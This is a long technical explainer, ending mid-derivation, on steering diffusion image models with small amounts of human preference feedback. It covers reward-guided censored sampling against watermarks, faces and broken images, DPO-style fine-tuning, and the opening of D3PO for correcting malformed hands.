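# Steering Image Diffusion Models with Small Amounts of Human Preference Feedback

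## How diffusion models make images and where human judgements can act on them

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise a little at a time. Research on these models usually uses Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone can download. Training on captioned images fits the network to the way words and pictures go together, but it provides no direct information about what people think of the results, such as whether a hand looks right or whether the picture is what the user had in mind. Researchers add that information by showing people the model's images and using their judgements to change what the model produces.

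Most of this work relies on hundreds of thousands of human judgements, but some of it uses only a few dozen or a few thousand. Knowing how a diffusion model makes an image helps explain how so few could be enough.

### From noise to image

During training, a program mixes a real image with Gaussian noise (independent random numbers from a bell curve), and the network has to predict the noise. The training loss is

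$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ is the image mixed with noise at level $t$, $c$ is the caption, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the prediction of a network with weights $\theta$. The double bars measure how far off the prediction is, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, noise samples and noise levels.

In Stable Diffusion, $z$ is the latent, a compressed version of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed this approach in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, observing that most of the bits in a digital image encode detail nobody can see. They first train an encoder to shrink the image and a decoder to restore it, then do all the noising and denoising on the latent. The encoder usually shrinks each side by a factor of eight, according to the survey *Efficient Diffusion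 Models* by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), so a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid.

Generation runs the other way. It begins with an array of pure noise, $z_T$, the initial noise. At each step the network's prediction gives a mean for the next, slightly cleaner latent, and a sampler draws that latent from a bell curve around the mean:

$$p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)=\mathcal{N}\big(z_{t-1};\,\mu_\theta(z_t,t,c),\,\sigma_t^2 I\big)$$

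Here $\mu_\theta$ is the mean, $\sigma_t$ is the spread at step $t$, and $I$ means that each number in the latent is drawn independently. Some samplers set the spread to zero, in which case the prompt and the initial noise completely determine the image. After about 20 to 50 steps, the decoder turns the last latent, $z_0$, into an image. The sequence from $z_T$ to $z_0$ is called the denoising trajectory.

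The prompt enters through cross-attention. A text encoder converts the words into vectors, and many layers of the network compute how strongly each position in the latent should draw on each word. The weights for a word such as "apple" form an attention map, which shows roughly where the apple will appear. Most systems also amplify the prompt's influence with classifier-free guidance. At every step they compute one noise prediction with the prompt, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$, and one without, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$, and combine them as $w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)+(1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$. Stable Diffusion's default for $w$ is 7.5, well above the value of 1 that would leave the prediction with the prompt unchanged.

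### Why the same prompt succeeds and fails

Changing only the initial noise can change an image's layout and whether it matches the prompt. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for two objects, varying the objects and backgrounds, and compared random seeds, the numbers from which a computer generates the noise. Seed 50 tended to put the objects side by side near the centre with room around them, and 14 of its 16 images were correct. Seed 23 often squeezed the objects into tiny areas or left them out, and 3 of its 16 images were correct. These are hand-picked examples. In a larger test with five seeds and 480 images per seed, the share of images with the requested four objects ranged from 28.3% to 41.0% across seeds. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, counted the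 objects and may have miscounted some.

The seed affects overall image quality as well as counting. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop*, a 2024 study of 1,024 seeds, found clear differences in quality between the best and worst seeds of Stable Diffusion 2.0, and the ranking largely held on a second set of prompts. The paper also concludes that the initial noise controls the content, because switching seeds partway through generation produced no visible change. The evidence for this is limited, since the test used only two seeds and a sampler, DDIM, that in its usual setting adds no fresh noise after the start. Stronger guidance does not correct every bad seed either. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) describes some initial noises that drift away from the prompt even when guidance is strong, and others that follow it when guidance is weak.

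For any prompt, a model has a base success rate, which is the share of acceptable images it produces before any steering. In tests by Li and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a rate of 75.0% on prompts for two objects and 16.7% on prompts for six. The rate matters because people can only approve images that the model produces.

### What one judgement can convey

A judgement, or label, is one human verdict on an image or a set of images. It carries at most log₂ n bits of information, where n is the number of possible answers.

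| Form of judgement | Ceiling | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad, one image | 1 bit | Which of two good images is better |
| A over B | 1 bit | Whether either image is acceptable |
| Best of 8 | 3 bits | The order of the other seven |
| The 3 best of 10 | 6.9 bits | The order within the chosen three and within the rest |

Real judgements convey less information than these figures. A good-or-bad label carries a full bit only when both answers are equally likely. It averages 0.65 bits at a base success rate of one in six and 0.08 bits at one in a hundred, so a person who rejects a long run of failures conveys very little for the effort. Inconsistency also reduces the information. If either image in a comparison is equally likely to be the preferred one, a person who picks the image they prefer nine times in ten conveys about half a bit.

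A choice from a larger set can give more information, but the person has to look at more images. Choosing the best of eight yields at most 0.375 bits per image viewed, less than choosing from a pair. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2019) studied the related problem of putting items in complete order from noisy choices. It found that, in the worst case, larger sets reduce the number of choices needed by at most a constant factor compared with pairs. Steering rarely needs a complete order, so this result is only a reason for caution about larger sets. The format also affects how well people answer. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) piloted a web app for collecting preferences and found that showing two images with the option of a tie produced more engagement and better agreement between raters than showing two images without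 ties or four images.

*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) argues for collecting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings early, to find out roughly which items are good, and comparisons later, to separate the good ones. Early comparisons risk spending effort on two bad items. Late ratings can't separate two items that both get a thumbs-up, and people may disagree about what deserves one. The paper's simulations use a fixed pool of candidates, whereas a diffusion model keeps producing new ones, but the same reasoning seems to apply.

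Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 860 million weights, while five hundred good-or-bad labels contain at most 500 bits of information. So few labels cannot teach a network what a hand looks like, but they can show which of the things it already produces some of the time somebody wants more often.

### Five places to act

The prompt is the shallowest place to intervene. A user or a program can reword it, or keep the wording and adjust the vectors that the text encoder produces from it. Kirstain and colleagues varied both the initial noise and the phrasing, with additions such as "award-winning", and had an automatic scorer choose among the results. Human raters preferred the chosen image to the plain model's output 71.4% of the time. Because this approach leaves the model unchanged, it can't help when no wording produces the right image.

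Judgements can also act on the initial noise, $z_T$. The simplest way is to reuse seeds that produced good images, although this narrows the variety of images. *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws new noise close to the noise behind images that a person approved. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) optimises the noise instead. It fits a scoring function to one user's past choices, computes how a small change in each number of $z_T$ would alter the score of the finished image, and changes the noise to raise that score. The scoring function must be differentiable, so a person's direct judgements can't take its place, and the calculation must run back through the whole generation process.

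A third option is guidance, which adds a correction to each denoising step during sampling without changing the model's weights. A small classifier trained on good and bad examples can supply the direction that would make a partly denoised latent more acceptable. However, people can only label finished images. Early latents are close to pure noise, and Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* that even an expert would struggle to grade them.

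The attention layers, which sit between the prompt and the pixels, are one place to steer the image. Ma and colleagues describe Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that replaces attention maps during part of the denoising to change an object while preserving the rest of the picture. Human feedback can act on the same layers, for instance if the program feeds in features from images a person liked. Attention maps may contain useful information for this, since Li and colleagues found that correct and incorrect images of the same prompt had visibly different average attention maps.

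Finally, fine-tuning uses judgements to change the model's weights. Every later image then benefits without extra work at generation time, but any mistakes the model learns also persist. The two main families of methods use either rewards or pairs of compared images.

### Changing the weights with rewards

DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation) comes from Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. It treats each denoising step as an action and hands out a reward once the image is finished. The probability of a whole image is intractable, but the probability of one step is just the bell curve given above, so a program can compute it exactly. The update follows this gradient:

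$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)}\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)\;r(z_0,c)\right]$$

$J$ is the average reward, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in weight space that increases a quantity fastest. The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over trajectories that the model generated with its previous weights, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and the sum runs over the $T$ steps of each trajectory. The term with the logarithm is the change in weights that would make a given step more likely. It is multiplied by $r(z_0,c)$, the reward of the finished image for prompt $c$, so the steps that produced the image become more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative. The fraction corrects for changes in the weights since the model generated the images, which allows several updates per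 batch. Black and colleagues clip this fraction so that no update moves the weights too far.

Every step of a trajectory gets the same reward, whether or not it had anything to do with the result. The signal is therefore noisy and the method needs many scored images, more than a person would care to grade. The standard remedy is a reward model, a network that learns from human judgements to score new images in people's place. It usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice:

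$$P(A\succ B\mid c)=\sigma\big(r(A,c)-r(B,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers image $A$ to image $B$ for prompt $c$, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The probability is one half when the two scores are equal and moves towards 0 or 1 as the gap between them grows. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The reward model can then score any number of images, but its scores become unreliable for images unlike those it learned from. A diffusion model trained on these scores may drift towards such images.

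### Changing the weights with pairs

DPO, direct preference optimisation, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised it for language models. They began with the usual goal of raising the reward while staying close to a reference model, normally the model before fine-tuning. For any reward function, the best model under that goal has a known form, and one can turn the formula round to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that contains no reward model:

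$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)\right]$$

The average is over pairs in which people preferred output $x^w$ to output $x^l$ for prompt $c$. The model being trained assigns probability $\pi_\theta$ to an output, the reference model assigns it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\sigma$ is the function defined above. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference. Training raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the current model still orders wrongly.

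For images, $\pi_\theta(x\mid c)$ is the probability of a whole image, which is intractable to compute. Diffusion-DPO (2023) uses denoising error instead. It adds noise to both images in a pair and trains the network to improve on the reference model's noise prediction more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. A later variant, Diffusion-KTO, learns from likes and dislikes of single images instead of pairs.

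Much of this work uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) because fine-tuning every weight takes a great deal of memory. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses $W+BA$. For a 768 by 768 matrix and thin matrices of width 4, the number of trainable values falls from 589,824 to 6,144. This saves memory but does not by itself reduce the number of judgements that training needs.

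### What counts as small

Pick-a-Pic is the reference point for large preference datasets. Kirstain and colleagues collected it through their web app from people generating images for their own purposes. They trained the reward model PickScore on 583,747 pairs from 4,375 users. On held-out pairs, PickScore matched the user's choice 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. Training took less than an hour on eight GPUs, so most of the effort was in collecting the judgements. Diffusion-DPO used the second version of the dataset, which has 851,293 pairs excluding ties, according to *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026). At five seconds a pair, judging them all would take nearly 1,200 hours, while 500 judgements would take about 42 minutes.

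A dataset of that size still may not serve a particular goal. Pick-a-Pic's users said which image they preferred, but nobody asked them whether the fingers or the count were correct. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favours the more attractive image, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt, and a general reward model can fail completely on a narrow task. Pooling judgements from thousands of people also averages away their differences, which is a problem when the goal is personal. The human experts who reached only 68.0% did not know what the original user wanted, and adding more experts would not have changed that. Bai and colleagues measured the loss from pooling among Pick-a-Pic's users. For people with 31 to 60 recorded choices, scoring weights fitted to the individual predicted new choices with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for one set of weights shared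 by everyone.

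## Removing watermarks, faces and broken images with minutes of labelling

General preference datasets are poorly suited to a goal as narrow as removing one unwanted feature. Such a feature is also quick to label, since a person can usually tell within a second or two whether a picture has a watermark. In *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023) tested how little labelling is needed. They left the diffusion model's weights unchanged, trained a small reward model on good-or-bad labels, and used it to guide sampling. In five tests, two to fifteen minutes of labelling cut the share of unwanted images by a factor of 9 to 69.

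### The target and the guidance term

Let $p(x)$ be the probability with which the model produces image $x$, and $r(x)$ the probability that a person would call that image acceptable. The goal is to sample from

$$p_{\text{good}}(x)\propto p(x)\,r(x)$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to". A watermarked image has $r$ close to 0 and almost disappears. Images with $r$ close to 1 keep their frequencies relative to one another, so in principle the variety of acceptable images survives.

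To sample from this distribution, the program needs to know how $r$ should change each denoising step. An image at noise level $t$ is $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of the model's images at that noise level. A trained network's noise prediction is, up to a scale factor, the direction in which $p_t$ rises fastest:

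$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\approx-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)$$

Now suppose that the clean images came from $p_{\text{good}}$ instead. With $q_t(x_t\mid x_0)$ for the probability that noise turns $x_0$ into $x_t$, their distribution at noise level $t$ would be

$$\int p(x_0)\,r(x_0)\,q_t(x_t\mid x_0)\,dx_0\;\propto\;p_t(x_t)\,r_t(x_t),\qquad r_t(x_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(x_0)\mid x_t\right]$$

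The new factor, $r_t(x_t)$, is the chance that a half-finished image will turn out acceptable. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so steering only requires one extra term in the noise prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\omega\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log r_t(x_t)$$

The guidance weight $\omega$ sets the strength of the correction. At $\omega=1$, with perfect networks and very small steps, the result is a sample from $p_{\text{good}}$. Yoon and colleagues describe larger weights as a heuristic for sampling roughly from $p(x)\,r(x)^\omega$.

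Nobody has to grade a half-finished image to train $r_t$. A person labels finished images, the program adds noise to them at random levels, and each noisy copy keeps the label of its original. The drawback is that the reward model then has to work on noisy inputs, and in 2023 few pretrained classifiers could do that. A second version of the method gets round this by scoring a prediction of the finished image:

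$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The program replaces $r_t(x_t)$ with $r(\hat x_0)$ and works out how a small change in $x_t$ would alter the score by tracing the calculation back through the diffusion network. An ordinary image classifier can now supply $r$, but the result is only approximate. The correct factor is the average score of all the clean images that $x_t$ might become, whereas this version scores the average of those images. If half of them have a watermark, the average is a blurred picture with a faint watermark, and its score could be almost anything. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no mathematical guarantee, and they adopted it because it had worked well in earlier research on "universal guidance".

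The method uses two refinements from the same research. In backward guidance, the program adjusts the predicted clean image directly to raise its score, then calculates the noise prediction that would have produced the adjusted image. In recurrence, it takes a denoising step, adds the noise back and repeats the step, four times in these tests. Both refinements require extra computation but no extra labels.

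### Three ways to save labels

When unwanted images are rare, a batch of labels contains many acceptable images and only a few bad ones. Yoon and colleagues trained five small reward models on such a batch. All five saw the same bad images, but each saw a different random draw of equally many acceptable ones. The final score is the product of the five:

$$r(x)=\prod_{k=1}^{5}r_k(x)$$

One low score is enough to make the product low, so an image needs a high score from all five models. The training loss also favours rejecting doubtful images, because it weights a mistake on an acceptable image a tenth as heavily as a mistake on a bad one in most of the tests, and even less in the simplest.

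When unwanted images are common, the labelling goes in rounds. A person labels some ordinary output, and the program trains a reward model on the labels and uses it to guide the generation of new images. The person labels those too, and the program retrains on everything collected so far. The bad images in later rounds are the ones the current reward model fails to prevent, so labelling them helps correct its mistakes. This resembles DAgger, an imitation learning method in which an expert corrects a learner in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to.

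The third device is pretraining. For the harder tests, Yoon and colleagues started from ResNet18, a small image classifier already trained on the more than one million labelled photographs of ImageNet. They replaced its last layer and retrained the whole network on their own labels. They also tried the bedroom test, described below, with a reward model trained from scratch. That model fitted its training labels but correctly classified only 43% of the acceptable images in a separate test set. Under its guidance, 15.7% of the generated bedrooms were broken, compared with 12.6% with no guidance. The comparison with the pretrained model isn't clean, because the model trained from scratch also had a different architecture and scored noisy images instead of predicted clean ones. Still, the gap is large, which suggests that the few minutes of labelling depend heavily on the much larger labelling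 effort behind ImageNet.

### The five tests

In the simplest test, Yoon and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 images of handwritten sevens, then tried to stop it from generating sevens with a bar through the stem. In the second, they tried to remove the Shutterstock watermark that a latent diffusion model had learned to reproduce from photographs of churches. The third test used images of tench, a freshwater fish that people mostly photograph in the hands of whoever caught it. More than two thirds of the model's tench pictures showed a human face, and they tried to remove the faces while keeping the fish.

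The fourth test, on bedrooms, was meant as a worst case. The researchers listed seven kinds of "broken" image, including misshapen beds, bent walls and unrecognisable objects. The last test gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompt "A photo of a human", which sometimes produced images with prominent text, or with text and no human.

| Test | Unwanted examples used | Labels | Labelling time | Unwanted before | Unwanted after |
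|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed sevens | 10 | about 100 | under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Church watermarks | 30 | about 260 (estimate) | about 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Faces with tench | 30, in three rounds | about 220 (estimate) | at most 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Broken bedrooms | 100 | about 900 | about 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
| Stray text | 100 | about 600 | at most 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

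The two estimates come from dividing the number of examples needed by the rate at which they appeared. The tench reward model trained on only 60 labels, but by the third round faces were so scarce that finding ten would have taken about 130 images. In the last two tests, the person labelled between one and two images a second. For the tench, they only had to click on the bad images in a set.

The tests also show how much each technique contributed. For the four tests that used the ensemble, the table gives the share of unwanted images that remained under four versions of the method.

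| Test | One reward model, balanced labels | One reward model, all labels | Five models multiplied | Five models plus extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed sevens | 1.30% | 0.98% | 0.60% | 0.42% |
| Church watermarks | 3.02% | 3.84% | 1.36% | 0.76% |
| Broken bedrooms | 8.68% | 8.48% | 4.56% | 1.36% |
| Stray text | 7.10% | 7.95% | 3.86% | 1.24% |

A single model gained little or nothing from the additional acceptable images, and in two tests it did worse with them. Five models sharing the same labels roughly halved the failures. In the two hardest tests, the extra computation then removed about two thirds of the remaining failures.

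For the tench, the rate fell from 68.6% to 17.8% after the first round, 7.5% after the second and 2.2% after the third. The extra computation brought it to 1.0%. Yoon and colleagues also trained on the same number of labels collected all at once. This reduced the rate to only 10.7% with as many labels as two rounds used, and to 6.8% with as many as three rounds used. Labels that targeted the model's own mistakes therefore helped more than additional labels of the original kind.

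### Guidance compared with throwing images away

A trained reward model could also be used to filter generated images. Accepting each image with probability $r(x)$ would give exactly the target distribution without using gradients. Yoon and colleagues tested a cruder filter that rejects every image scoring below a threshold.

The filter for tench images used the reward model from the first round, which was trained on twenty labels. At a threshold of 0.5, it let through 28.2% of images, and 32.0% of those still showed a face. At 0.8, it let through 25.5%, and 29.8% of those showed a face. With guidance from the same reward model at a weight of 5, 17.8% of images showed a face. The filter's figures imply that at the 0.5 threshold it passed about 13% of the images with faces and 61% of those without. A filter can be no more accurate than its classifier, and this one was rather poor. Guidance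 may do better because it can push an image well past the threshold.

The case for guidance is weaker for the bedrooms. Filtering appears to have left 4.16% broken images at a threshold of 0.5 and 2.30% at 0.8. Guidance by the ensemble alone left 4.56%, so guidance beat the filter only with backward guidance and recurrence added. The filter accepted 74.5% and 55.8% of images at the two thresholds, which Yoon and colleagues consider a drawback. But even the lower rate means generating fewer than two images on average for each one kept, while recurrence performs every denoising step four times and also calculates gradients. Anyone who can tolerate 2.3% failures might reasonably prefer the filter.

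Later theory gives a reason to use both. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) studies guidance towards distributions of the form $p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$, which include the target above if the reward is the logarithm of the acceptance probability. Practical methods estimate the effect of the reward from one or a few guesses at the finished image. In simple cases that can be solved exactly, this makes samples crowd too tightly around the highest-scoring images of their own kind and keeps them from moving to a distant kind that scores better. In one example with two well-separated clusters, only one acceptable, guidance left half the samples in the wrong cluster, while generating $n$ samples and keeping the best reduced that share to $2^{-n}$.

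Their tests on FLUX.1, a large text-to-image model, showed similar behaviour. When the reward was blueness, guidance turned the whole picture blue and lost the artist specified in the prompt. Weakening the guidance in the early steps reduced the problem. They analysed estimates that use sampled clean images, whereas Yoon and colleagues score a single average, so the result applies only by analogy to the church, bedroom and Stable Diffusion tests. It applies less to the sevens and the tench, where the reward model learned $r_t$ directly from noisy copies.

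### When unwanted images are rare

The bad examples are the scarce ingredient, and a person has to look through the model's output to find them. If a share $q$ of images is unwanted, collecting $m$ unwanted examples takes on average

$$N=\frac{m}{q}$$

labels. Ten examples at a rate of 11.9% take about 84 labels, give or take 25, which agrees with the roughly 100 that the crossed sevens needed. At a rate of 1% the same ten examples take 1,000 labels, and at 0.1% they take 10,000. At the bedroom test's pace of one label a second, 10,000 labels would take nearly three hours. A harder task that needs a hundred examples would take 100,000 labels, or about 28 hours. "Minutes of feedback" is therefore only true for faults that show up fairly often.

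Labelling in rounds makes bad images even harder to find. Once guidance has cut their share to 1%, finding ten more takes about a thousand more labels, which is why Yoon and colleagues used rounds only where bad images began as the majority. When acceptable images are the rare ones, the problem should be easier to handle, because each round of guidance makes them more common.

Bad examples can also come from outside the model. Yoon and colleagues replaced the model's own watermarked images with 30 screenshots of watermarked church photographs from the Shutterstock website. The share of generated images with watermarks fell from 11.4% to 1.4%, compared with 0.76% when they used the model's own images. With outside examples, the effort of training doesn't depend on how often the model fails. This works for watermarks because examples are easy to find, but there is no obvious collection of photographs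 of bedrooms with the defects a diffusion model produces.

Checking the result also takes more work. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1%, someone has to look at about 3,000 images and find no failures.

### How far the evidence goes

Even at the higher rates in these tests, evaluation took far more labelling than training did. Each reported rate is an average over five trials of 500 images, or 1,000 for the tench, so the five main results alone required about 15,000 judgements. Without this evaluation, a team that trained a reward model in three minutes would not know whether it had worked. The smallest rates are still a little uncertain, since the 0.42% rate for crossed sevens represents about ten images out of 2,500.

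The researchers supplied the human feedback themselves. This hardly matters for watermarks or faces, which anybody would label the same way, but it matters more for the bedroom images, where the written rules counted impossible reflections and garbled lettering as acceptable. Someone with a different idea of "broken" would need different labels and might see a smaller improvement. The church test was also narrow, covering only Shutterstock's logo and web address, although the faint white lines that usually accompany them became less common too.

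The evidence is weakest on diversity. Yoon and colleagues judged it by eye and published large sets of unselected samples so that readers could too. There are reasons to expect some loss. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) notes that classifier guidance noticeably reduces the diversity of samples, and the settings in these tests were much stronger than the formula $p(x)\,r(x)$ suggests. Multiplying five reward models that agree is equivalent to using $r^5$, and the Stable Diffusion test added a guidance weight of 4, for a total of about $r^{20}$. An image that scores 0.9 from each model would then keep only 12% of the weight of an image that scores 1. Good images that score slightly lower because they are unusual could become rare, and counting watermarks would not reveal this.

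As with other methods that need so few labels, the diffusion model learns nothing new. Without guidance, all five models already produced acceptable images, at rates from 31.4% for the tench to 88.6% for the churches. Guidance made acceptable images more common but was not designed to improve them.

### Preference-based guidance since 2023

Most later work on guidance by preference has a broader goal, which is to make images that people in general like better, and it uses much more data. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, replaced the reward model with two fine-tuned copies of the diffusion model. One copy learned from the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic and the other from the rejected ones. At each step, the difference between their noise predictions corrects the original model:

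$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{base}}+w\,(\epsilon_{+}-\epsilon_{-})$$

The correction is closely related to the earlier formula. If the first copy has learned $p(x)\,r(x)$ and the second $p(x)\,(1-r(x))$, their ratio is $r/(1-r)$, so the correction follows the odds that an image is acceptable. On SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5, the guided images beat those of the unguided model in 70.8% of comparisons, averaged over six automatic scorers and two sets of prompts, compared with 65.2% for a model fine-tuned with Diffusion-DPO. Training used about 900,000 pairs. Jiang and colleagues also measured diversity by the average distance between images in the feature space of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Guidance improved the scores up to a weight of about 6, after which they declined.

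*PC-Diffusion* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the 2023 design. It trains a small classifier on Pick-a-Pic pairs and uses the classifier's gradient to guide an unchanged Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training ran for 2,000 steps with a batch size of 2 on eight GPUs. This used 4,000 pairs, or 32,000 if each GPU had its own batch, so the method may need only a small part of the dataset. Its images scored higher on PickScore than the plain model's for 61.6% of one set of prompts and 75.2% of another. Against a model fine-tuned with DPO, they scored higher for 56.6% and 51.3%. All these comparisons relied on automatic scorers, and PickScore is likely to be biased towards the classifier because both were trained on Pick-a-Pic.

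*Contrastive Gradient Guidance for Test-Time Multi-Preference Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) is the closest recent work in scale. It also guides by the difference between a favoured and an unfavoured model, and in one experiment each was trained on only 1,000 images. A program made the examples by strengthening or weakening the red in existing pictures, so nobody labelled anything. On a redness scale from 1 to 10, the average score of the outputs rose from 5.91 to 6.80, while PickScore fell slightly. An overall colour cast is much easier to learn than a misshapen bed, so we can't infer much from this experiment about how many human labels a subtler fault would need.

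When bad examples are scarce, a published model fine-tuned to produce one particular style can also serve as the unfavoured side, with no new labels or training. Lu and colleagues used a public Studio Ghibli model to steer SDXL away from that style, even on prompts that named it. A negative prompt, which lists in words what the image should avoid, removed the style equally well but turned the illustrations into photographs, while guidance kept them as illustrations. The method is approximate because adding noise to a product of distributions does not give the product of the noisy distributions, a problem that also affects large guidance weights. It is also slow, since combining five preferences took eight network evaluations per denoising step.

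Two other papers get the reward from a different source. *DRM* (2026) builds a reward model on a pretrained diffusion network, which can score the intermediate steps directly because it has already learned to interpret noisy images. This could combine pretraining with a reward model that works at every noise level, whereas Yoon and colleagues had to choose between the two. *Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (Yeh, Lee and Chen, 2024) trains no reward model. It steers by choosing the random noise added during denoising, which requires no gradient, so a person's judgements can serve as the reward directly. However, the method doesn't learn from those judgements, so every new image needs more of them.

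## D3PO: correcting hands with five thousand judgements and no reward model

A pretrained image classifier learned to recognise a watermark from only thirty bad examples. Malformed hands are harder for a program to recognise, and in 2023 no reliable automatic test for them existed. Yang and colleagues therefore developed direct preference for denoising diffusion policy optimisation (D3PO), which fine-tunes Stable Diffusion directly on human judgements, without a reward model. With 5,000 judgements, D3PO raised the share of normal-looking hands from about one in eight to one in three.

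### Why hands

Hands have a complicated structure and usually take up little of a picture, and image models often give them missing, extra or fused fingers. According to *HandCraft* (2024), which presents a system for repairing malformed hands, people are so sensitive to errors in the human form that a bad hand can make a portrait look uncanny. In *HandEval*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe a picture of a boy trapped under rubble that spread online after an earthquake in Tibet. The boy appeared to have six fingers, which helped expose the picture as AI-generated.

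People don't always agree about which hands are wrong. For *ArtifactLens*, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) had ten people check 600 generated images each for hand faults. Their agreement was 0.639 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed most about hands that were small, blurred, partly hidden or drawn in an artistic style. Yang and colleagues used the prompt "1 hand", which makes the hand the subject of the picture and should avoid most of these cases.

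In 2023, a person had to check generated images for malformed bodies. Automatic detectors began to appear in 2024, and most were trained on tens of thousands of labelled images. *Detecting Human Artifacts from Text-to-Image Models* (2024), for example, used about 33,000.

### From whole trajectories to single steps

Like DDPO, D3PO treats denoising as a chain of decisions. The state $s_t$ consists of the prompt $c$, the step number $t$ and the current latent $z_t$. The action $a_t$ is the next latent, $z_{t-1}$, and the policy $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the model's probability of sampling it, $p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)$. In these tests, generating an image took 20 decisions.

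For a whole trajectory, the log ratio in the DPO loss is a sum over steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(z_{t-1}\mid z_t,c)}$$

Putting this sum into the DPO loss would require the program to hold the network's intermediate results for every step in memory while it computed the gradient. Yang and colleagues estimated that this would take about 6 GB per latent even with LoRA, or more than 100 GB for a trajectory, while their four graphics cards had 32 GB each.

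The gradient of the loss is a single number multiplied by a sum of one-step gradients, so a program could compute the number first without storing anything, then go through the steps again and add up their gradients one at a time. This would take more computation but little more memory than a single step. Yang and colleagues changed the objective instead.

They began by applying the Bradley-Terry model to the total rewards of two trajectories. They then replaced each total reward with an action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. With $w$ for the preferred trajectory and $l$ for the rejected one, the probability becomes

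$$P(w\succ l)\approx\sigma\big(Q^*(s^w,a^w)-Q^*(s^l,a^l)\big)$$

Yang and colleagues give a bound on the error of this replacement, but it is too loose to give much reassurance. If the action values span a range of 2 and the total reward varies around its expected value with a variance of 0.1, the bound on the difference between the two probabilities is 0.99 at 95% confidence, and no two probabilities can differ by more than 1. The proof also treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages, and the two are not generally equal.

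The next step uses DPO's objective, with the action value in place of the reward:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[Q^*(s,a)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

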